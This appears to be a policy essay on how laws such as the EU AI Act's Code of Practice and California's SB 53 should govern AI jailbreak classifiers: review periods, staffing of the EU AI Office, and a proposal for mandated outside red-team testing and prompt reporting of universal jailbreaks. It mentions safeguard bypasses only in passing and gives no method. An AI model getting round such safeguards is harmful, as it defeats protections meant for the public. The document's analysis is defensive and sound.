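But cryptographers can estimate how much computing the best known attack on an encryption method would take, and for a sound method it is far more than anyone has. The best AI safeguards have broken after hours or days of expert work, and nobody can promise that one will hold until 2035. A new encryption standard also goes through years of public attempts to break it, while a new classifier may have had only weeks of testing. Making a classifier stricter often blocks harmless messages too, which stronger encryption doesn't do.

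A retirement date set years ahead for an AI safeguard would be mostly guesswork. A short review period with conditions for earlier replacement makes more sense. A developer might review a classifier every three months, and sooner if someone publishes a universal jailbreak or a free model becomes as capable as the developer's own. The EU Code comes close to this when it calls for companies to state what would undermine their case for releasing a model.

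### Easy to check or able to adapt

A big advantage of fixed requirements is that inspectors can check them. Suppose a law in early 2025 had required separate classifiers for requests and answers, the design Anthropic had just published. Inspectors could have quickly confirmed whether a company had them. But within about a year, Anthropic had developed a replacement that needed much less computing power. The law would have kept the older design in use, or at least made companies run both.

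Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a solution in which the state starts with transparency and gathers evidence for later rules without freezing the technology.

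Flexible rules avoid requiring an outdated classifier, but they let developers judge their own safeguards, at least at first. A company under pressure to release a model has an incentive to conclude that its safeguards are robust enough. A developer's account can also be incomplete even under close scrutiny, as when Anthropic's first public account of the June bypass left out the exploit code. Outsiders therefore need to be able to check the company's judgement, which requires skilled staff.

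The EU has few staff to evaluate AI models. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit. They had also warned that nobody at the office was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI. Without more people, the EU may have to rely largely on what companies write about themselves.

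A better compromise would specify the testing and reporting but let developers choose their safeguards. A law could require outside experts to attack each high-risk system every few months with current methods, and require the developer to report any universal jailbreak within days, even if no one had used it. An inspector could easily check whether the tests and reports had been done, and a developer could replace its classifiers whenever it found something better. None of the laws described here clearly takes this approach. It would be expensive because good testers are scarce, and regulators would have to keep the details secret to avoid helping attackers.

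The testing rules would need updating too, as the laws' existing thresholds show. The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. The drafters expected the Code's safety chapter to apply to between five and 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. California's threshold is ten times higher, so it could cover too few models if smaller ones become dangerous. But SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of the models and developers it covers.
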